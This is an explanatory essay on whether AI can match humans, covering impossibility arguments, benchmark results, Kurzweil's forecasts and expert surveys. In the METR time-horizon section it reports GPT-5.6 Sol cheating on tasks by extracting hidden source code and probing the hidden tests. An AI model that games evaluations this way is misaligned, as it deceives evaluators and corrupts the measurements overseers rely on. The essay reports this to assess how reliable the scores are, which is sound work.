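Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can emulate the brain well enough to engineer human-level AI. According to Rapaport's summary of their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), engineering intelligence comparable to a human's requires emulating the human neurocognitive system in software, which in turn requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They hold that nobody can produce such a model because the brain is a complex system.

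Landgrebe and Smith say that averaging a complex system's behaviour over time and space discards important information, and that this behaviour can depend on events in the distant past. For example, a remark at dinner may offend someone because of an argument twenty years earlier, which an average over many dinners would not reveal. They conclude that statistical models trained on samples will fail, and that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that has to replace people in natural environments. They apply this to language in particular, saying there is no distribution from which to draw adequate training material.

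If Landgrebe and Smith are right, their argument rules out human-level behaviour in machines as well as consciousness. But Rapaport, a computer scientist, finds two large gaps in it. First, they show only that the kinds of mathematics now available are inadequate, which doesn't rule out other kinds. Second, their survey of existing mathematics is incomplete. They list three types of logic that a computer can handle, and Rapaport names three more, including one that researchers at his and Smith's own university had worked on for decades. He also notes that the textbook they cite on complex systems calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

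The other gap is that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. They want self-driving cars to have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which human drivers don't have. Rapaport would compare the total number of serious accidents, and accept that machines may have fewer of the usual kinds while causing some new ones. Human ability also varies, and a machine only has to fall within the human range. It could do so using different internal steps, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods.

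Predicting a system is also harder than behaving like one. A weather model can generate a realistic Parisian spring even though it can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on an afternoon three months from now. Likewise, an emulation would need to say the sort of thing a competent person might say, not predict what a certain person will say next Tuesday. Chalmers's definition of emulation requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith could still be right that approximate models break down in unfamiliar situations, but they would need to show that the breakdowns are worse than people's own.

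### A proof about learning from data

In the most ambitious recent objection, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable (*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). A problem is intractable when the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could finish. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, but argue that nobody can find the right program by learning from data in a feasible amount of time, so any AI built in the short run is at best a "decoy".

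They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds to a new situation *s* in a human-like way. The bar is very low:

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here *A*(*s*) is the program's response to situation *s*, *B* is the set of all possible responses, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of responses that would be human-like in that situation. If 5 out of 100 possible responses would be human-like, picking at random succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to beat 5% by a small margin, ε. The margin may shrink as the size *n* of the situations grows, though not too quickly. The engineer also doesn't need to succeed on every attempt.

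The proof shows that a method for this task would also solve another problem, known to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives samples of inputs and yes-or-no outputs, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. A learning method that found a better-than-chance program whenever one existed would solve this problem. Since the problem is intractable, no efficient learning method of that kind can exist.

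Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof is flawed because it requires a learning method to work on any collection of examples that a computer could efficiently generate, including ones scrambled by a cryptographic function. The engineer only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, human chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess. Computer scientists already knew that no method can learn everything, but this doesn't imply that no method can learn human behaviour.

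Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those images is intractable too, but neural networks learned to do it more than a decade ago. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which is trivial. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal of language and literature, reported the theorem from a talk by van Rooij with the condition that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Working systems do build in assumptions. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had an architecture suited to natural images, which helped them learn from examples where a blind search would have failed.

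A defender could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms produce outputs that nobody can predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps. People have small working memories and do long calculations on paper, and learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps. If the steps are missing, the task may be one that no human could do either, such as predicting a message encrypted with a secret key. He argues that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, and that anyone who tries will first need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like". He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

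Cognitive scientists still use the theorem, lately to argue against replacing human volunteers in experiments with AI systems. They can reconcile intractability with the evolution of human minds because they stress that companies build AI in hours, months or years, while evolution had eons. Even a repaired version would cover only one route, which is finding a program from examples of what people do. An emulation would instead copy the structure of a brain that already does those things.

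## What tests of current AI systems show

Tests measure what AI systems can do now and can't settle what machines could ever do. As of late 2026, AI systems beat most people at problems with a definite answer, such as a number, a solved puzzle or a working program. They do worse at open-ended work, where someone has to judge the quality of the result. There are few good comparisons of machines and people at physical work. Scores have risen so fast that a result from 2025 is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

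### Mathematics

FrontierMath, built by the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its top level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. QbitAI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

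Part of that rise may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, one of them in the program that marks the answers. In June, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch issued a corrected version, which cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. Errors in the answer key can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, so the old scores were probably a little too low. But Astra still had to solve the corrected problems, and it solved nearly all of them.

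A model could also do well because its developer trained it on the questions, which researchers call contamination. This is a reasonable worry with FrontierMath, because OpenAI funded it and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions. If GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised those, it should have done better on them than on the 20 that Epoch AI kept back, but Epoch found that it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the check gives no sign of memorisation, though it was small and came before Astra.

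Every FrontierMath problem already has a known answer. Open problems are a harder test, but the results are easy to misread. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he hadn't known about. The search was useful but produced no new mathematics.

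More recent claims go much further. OpenAI credits its GPT-5.6 Sol with settling the cycle double cover conjecture, a question from the 1970s about covering a network with loops that together use every link exactly twice. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

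A Lean check is strong evidence that the argument is valid, although people still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about. If the proof holds up, it would achieve something no mathematician has managed in the past 150 years. It wouldn't show what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge took part. Announcements of solved problems also don't give a success rate, because companies have little reason to list the problems their models failed to solve.

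### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the series that Chollet began, is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before launch. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, did not select them for skill at puzzles. People can solve all of the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

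When ARC Prize tested Astra in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference came from the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it had written. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that it could keep using earlier work.

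Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites independent researchers who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, but on this test the ARC Prize results point to memory instead. People keep their memory between moves, so the adapter seems the fairer comparison with humans, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

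OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and compressing the conversation tripled its scores. Many outlets still compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8%, unlike the 99.9%, came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still an enormous improvement.

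In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games. This is the result that should matter most to Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. But counting actions measures only the experience gained inside the game and leaves out the vast training that came before, which his definition includes.

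Astra's cost is another weakness. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so Astra's best run cost as much as about 1,470 human attempts. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI's practical ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) and explains how the measurement works in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

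METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one slow person from dominating. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. METR then runs the AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as:

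$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and β is 1. The system then has an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours. Its 99% horizon would be just under ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, but many employers would want a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%.

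The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring. The individual values are less certain than the overall rise. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes although the model hadn't changed. A correction in March then cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.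 *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires many tasks that it fails. When a model passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of very long ones, and a few changed results can move it by days.

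GPT-5.6 Sol showed how bad this can get. In June 2026 METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same basic agent set-up. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. Its horizon depended mostly on what METR did with those attempts:

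| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for anyone who wants to use the system for work, because an answer obtained by cheating is no use to them. But an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low as a measure of ability.

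### Passing the test and doing the job

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they come with full instructions and a program can usually check whether the agent succeeded. The people whose completion times set each task's length were new to the task, so a two-hour task is two hours of work for a new hire, not for an employee who already knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

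Test scores can understate or overstate a model's ability. In SWE-bench, a popular programming test, models try to fix real problems in open-source software, and automatic tests check the results. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had already screened for faults. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which made the models look worse than they were. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflated their scores. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the people who maintain the software rejected half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

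One way around these problems is to look at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

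In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from these figures that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, an earlier model than those in OpenAI's October data, was four hours.

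Some of that gap comes from measuring human time differently. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would turn four hours into 24 minutes. But newer models should have longer horizons than Mythos Preview, and using his estimate of those horizons, the gap at OpenAI is 33-fold. A tenfold difference in human speed can't explain all of that, so the messiness of real work probably matters too.

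Naam's comparison is limited because it includes no human success rate for the same tasks. Researchers fail too, especially in a field where most ideas don't work. They also choose which tasks to give the agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The figures are good evidence that companies can't yet leave agents to do an afternoon's research work unsupervised, but weaker evidence of how far the agents are behind people.

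*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two results from MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but the results are consistent with the limits of reinforcement learning, since nobody has a program that checks whether a research idea is worth a month's work.

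METR has also tested whether AI agents are worth the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. The test case was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed takes around 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, but says this estimate is very uncertain.

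Six models then tried to improve on the record, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make gains, but careful checking showed that these were random noise. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the best agents were already cheaper than people for small improvements, but not for large ones. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas could go into the project, though many weren't very original.

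### Offices, laboratories, homes and factories

Programming is a small part of the world's work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and estate agents. Experienced professionals supply tasks from their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a care plan, and other professionals compare the AI's version with a human one without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

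The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published a month after GDPval, produced very different results. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failed submissions had damaged files or missing parts.

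The two results are compatible. GDPval tasks come with the necessary documents and take a professional around seven hours, while the freelance projects took about 29 hours on average and often involved several file types. A longer project gives an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. But the 2.5% figure is for systems from October 2025, before the large gains of 2026, so it is weak evidence about Astra.

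AI systems have also been weak at using a computer as people do, by looking at the screen and clicking. People complete about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld test, which sets chores in ordinary programs. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks in a cleaned-up version, so models have roughly caught up with people on short chores of this kind.

AI models that give good answers don't always help people do practical work. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard biology procedures over eight weeks. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core series, against 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps. The trial shows that models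 from mid-2025 didn't make novices into competent technicians, but it didn't test today's models.

Most of the evidence on robots comes from demonstrations and from the companies that sell them. The American company Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had spent 11 months at a BMW factory, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. This was useful work, but it consisted of one repeated movement in a place built for machines. Homes are harder for robots to work in. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried the household robot NEO in October 2025, it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, and a person was controlling it remotely. Both cases are a year old, and neither compares the cost and reliability of a robot working alone with those of a paid worker.

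Physical work makes up a large share of the hours people worked in 2025, so success at a desk could leave AI well short of surpassing humans at most tasks. By kind of task, the evidence looks like this:

| Kind of task | Main evidence | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics with checkable answers | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (September 2026) | Above almost any single expert |
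| Unfamiliar puzzles with fixed rules | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels (September 2026) | Above the general public, at much higher cost; no test against experts |
| Self-contained software tasks | 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (spring 2026) | Near experts, but less reliable on long tasks |
| Well-defined office documents | Won or tied 83% of GDPval comparisons (March 2026) | Near or above experts |
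| Short chores on a computer | 75% on OSWorld, against about 72% for people (March 2026) | Near ordinary users |
| Real AI research tasks of two to four hours | 46% success without help (October 2026) | Probably below experts; no human success rate |
| Judging ideas and designing research | No useful test designs in METR's trial (November 2026) | Below experts |
| Complete freelance projects | 2.5% acceptable (October 2025) | Far below experts in 2025; later systems may differ |
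| Physical work in homes and factories | Company reports and demonstrations (2025) | Mostly unmeasured |

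## Extrapolated trends and expert forecasts

To predict when AI will surpass humans, forecasters must either extend a trend or ask well-informed people to guess. Ray Kurzweil extended a trend, using a theory of how technology grows to derive dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger of humans with AI. He has published dated predictions since the 1980s, so other people can check his record.

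### Kurzweil's growth law

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, starts from a mistake that he thinks most forecasters make. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so people expect the coming decades to bring about as much change as the last few did. He expected the 21st century to bring some 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2001. His argument goes roughly like this:

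1. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for about a century, through five kinds of hardware.
2. This growth will continue, because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next.
3. Computers will therefore reach and pass the processing capacity of the human brain on a schedule that we can calculate.
4. Enough capacity, with software modelled on the brain, will produce human-level intelligence.
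5. Machines will then pull ahead, because they are faster than neurons and can copy skills to each other, and people will merge with them.

The first step has the best evidence. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines, starting with those used in the 1890 US census. They span five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy, adjusted for inflation, doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, describes only integrated circuits.

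For the second step he offers a small model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that better computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

$$V = aW \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = bV = abW$$

*W* and *V* both grow exponentially because each grows in proportion to its own size. To explain why the doublings came faster over the century, he adds total spending on computing, which also grows exponentially. This makes the growth rate itself rise.

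The model does not account for discoveries getting harder. If each new advance became more difficult in proportion to what engineers already knew, we would have to divide the right-hand side by *W*, which leaves a constant, and knowledge would grow linearly. So the model shows that feedback can produce exponential growth under a generous assumption, and the evidence for that assumption is mostly the historical curve itself.

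For the third step, Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity from its 100 billion neurons, about 1,000 connections for each, and 200 calculations a second in each connection:

$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{16} \text{ calculations per second}$$

He expected $1,000 to buy this much in about 2023, and the capacity of ten billion brains in about 2049. The estimate of the brain's capacity is crude, but with exponential growth, an error by a factor of 100 would move the date by only about six years.

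He also expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010, and the fastest ones reached that speed in about 2012. Cheap hardware has fallen further behind his schedule. A graphics card that cost around $1,000 in 2023 performed about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, depending on the precision required, which is about 200 times too few to match the brain.

### From computing power to intelligence

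By Kurzweil's estimate, a few laboratories have owned a machine with the computing capacity of a human brain since about 2012. None of those machines could do an office worker's job at the time, because nobody had the software. Kurzweil had already called hardware capacity necessary but not sufficient in 2001. Even a smooth trend in computing prices therefore can't establish the fourth step. It is even weaker evidence for the merger, which depends on safe ways of connecting brains to machines.

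Kurzweil expected most of the software to come from copying the brain. Researchers would slice and scan a frozen brain, and later send tiny robots through the blood vessels of a living one. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed this in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their reasoning. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, because the science had barely begun and would have to accelerate massively.

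Allen and Greaves doubted that acceleration because of what they called the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases and specialised theories they need, so each further step takes more work. A scan wouldn't remove the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relays an example in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight, because we would also need to know how the parts work together.

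A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He gives a better answer in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to another critic. There he argues that the brain's design must be about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, because the design is in the genome, which holds only 30 to 100 million bytes once repetition is removed. The finished brain looks so complicated because growth applies the same instructions over and over.

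This limits how much information the design can contain, but a short description can still be very hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, and after more than two thousand years people were still discovering how to play it well. The genome also works only inside a cell that can read it, and an adult's abilities depend on decades of experience that the genome doesn't record.

Developers mostly took the third of Allen and Greaves's routes. They trained neural networks on text and on problems with checkable answers without first working out how the brain does it, so they didn't have to wait for the science that the complexity brake slowed. Allen and Greaves were probably right about neuroscience and wrong to think that AI depended on it so heavily. Kurzweil also relied on brain scanning, but a second idea of his has proved much more accurate. He wrote in 2001 that computers would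 be able to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature.

### Whether the curve will keep rising

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, objects to the second step. Growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. In the standard version, the growth rate at any moment is

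$$r\left(1 - \frac{x}{L}\right)$$

where *x* is the current level, *L* is the ceiling and *r* is the initial growth rate. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as at the start, and real data are too noisy to reveal the difference. A century of exponential growth is therefore what we would see whether the ceiling is a hundred times higher than today's level or a trillion times higher.

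Kurzweil agrees that every kind of hardware follows an S-curve, but he argues that when one kind nears its limit, engineers have strong reasons to develop another, so a chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. He counts at least four such transitions, which is some evidence for his view but doesn't guarantee a fifth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Manufacturers now stack some chips, but AI still runs on silicon, and much of the recent growth has come from using more processors at once. In 2001 Kurzweil thought computing wouldn't approach its physical limits this century, but by 2010 he expected it to reach them late in the century.

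The cost of using more processors is a problem for anyone who extrapolates recent progress in AI. Suppose the computing used in the largest projects grows fourfold each year while the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years. Spending then has to grow eightfold every two years. At that rate, the cost of a project would rise from $1 billion to about $500 billion in six years, and no company can sustain that growth for long. Electricity would also become a limit if chips didn't become efficient fast enough, and power stations take years to build.

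Kurzweil treats rising spending as part of his law of accelerating returns, because people put more money into a technology as it becomes more useful. That seems reasonable while computing is a small part of the economy. But his long historical curve measures computing per dollar. He often mentions that the curve continued through two world wars and the Great Depression, but that is evidence about prices and doesn't show that investors will keep multiplying their budgets.

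Researchers can extrapolate AI's performance instead of its computing power, which avoids having to infer intelligence from computing. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 judgements from experienced workers on how well AI models performed over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They found broad, gradual improvement rather than sudden jumps in particular kinds of work. If the trend holds, they expect models to reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

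This measure is closer to what we want to know than any chart of chip prices. But its standard of "minimally sufficient quality" is lower than matching the median professional, and the study leaves out physical work. The end of the curve is also the hardest part to predict. A straight line through the two success rates would pass 100% in about 2029, so the real curve has to flatten at some point, and whether it does so at 90% or at 99% matters a great deal to an employer.

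### Kurzweil's record

By his own count, Kurzweil made 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) judged 115 of them "entirely correct" by the end of 2009, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He therefore rated 86% as entirely or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, got a very different result in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), an audit on the discussion forum LessWrong. He divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Nine people took part, one of whom rated every statement, and another group worked separately through the volunteering site Youtopia. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers returned more than 3,000 ratings.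 Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the totals.

| Predictions for | Judges | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% wrong, 12% partially correct |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how generously Kurzweil marks his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as correct because people carry phones in their pockets and clip iPods to their blouses. He had also predicted that most portable computers wouldn't have keyboards, and he counts cameras and music players as computers. He marks a prediction "essentially correct" if it hadn't come true by the end of 2009 but looked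 only a few years away. He defends this by saying that his predictions were for decades, not single years.

That defence doesn't fit how he later described the score. He admitted to Fortune (2017) that he had been wrong to expect self-driving cars by 2009, and said that 86% of the predictions were correct and 78% "exactly to the year", which roughly matches his own count. But AI for Good quotes him as saying that "86% were correct to the year", although by his own review 12 of the predictions in that 86% were late.

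The volunteers' marks have problems too. They came largely from readers of one forum, who may have been harsher than average or unaware of some products. Results also depend on how the auditor divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives 50% for a forecast whose important part was wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* calls scoring him "a difficult and contentious exercise".

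Nobody knows how well another informed person would have done in 1999, so it's hard to say whether 42% is good. Many of the predictions were specific enough that a random guess would almost always fail. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself, and the evidence supports that conclusion. The fall from 42% to 24% suggests that Kurzweil gets worse as he looks further ahead, mainly because he expects things too early. His predictions about virtual reality were especially inaccurate. He thought that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images that people could mistake for a person in the room.

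His predictions about software seem to have been better than those about hardware and biology. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997. Speech recognition and everyday machine translation did arrive, though later than he predicted. I would therefore take 2029 more seriously than his average score suggests, and 2045 less seriously, because a merger would require the kind of biological technology that he tends to expect too soon.

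### What experts and forecasters expect

AI Impacts, which runs the largest surveys, asks researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio reports that the answers from the four rounds were 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023, and 2042 in the latest, published in September 2026. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and then to 2098.

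The latest answers date from December 2024, so they were 21 months old on publication, and the respondents hadn't seen any of the systems of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% of those invited replied, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 responses for analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

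The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists and others, along with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In April and May 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median probability of that was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Without the condition, the date by which they gave it a 50% chance would be later.

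Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who submits them, were much earlier. In late July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The second milestone is harder to reach partly because the system has to assemble a complicated model car as well as pass written tests.

The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of a race to build superhuman AI. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group thought AI companies would probably build systems smarter than humans within one to ten years. The group describes its scenarios as aids to strategy, not predictions.

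| Forecast | When made | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
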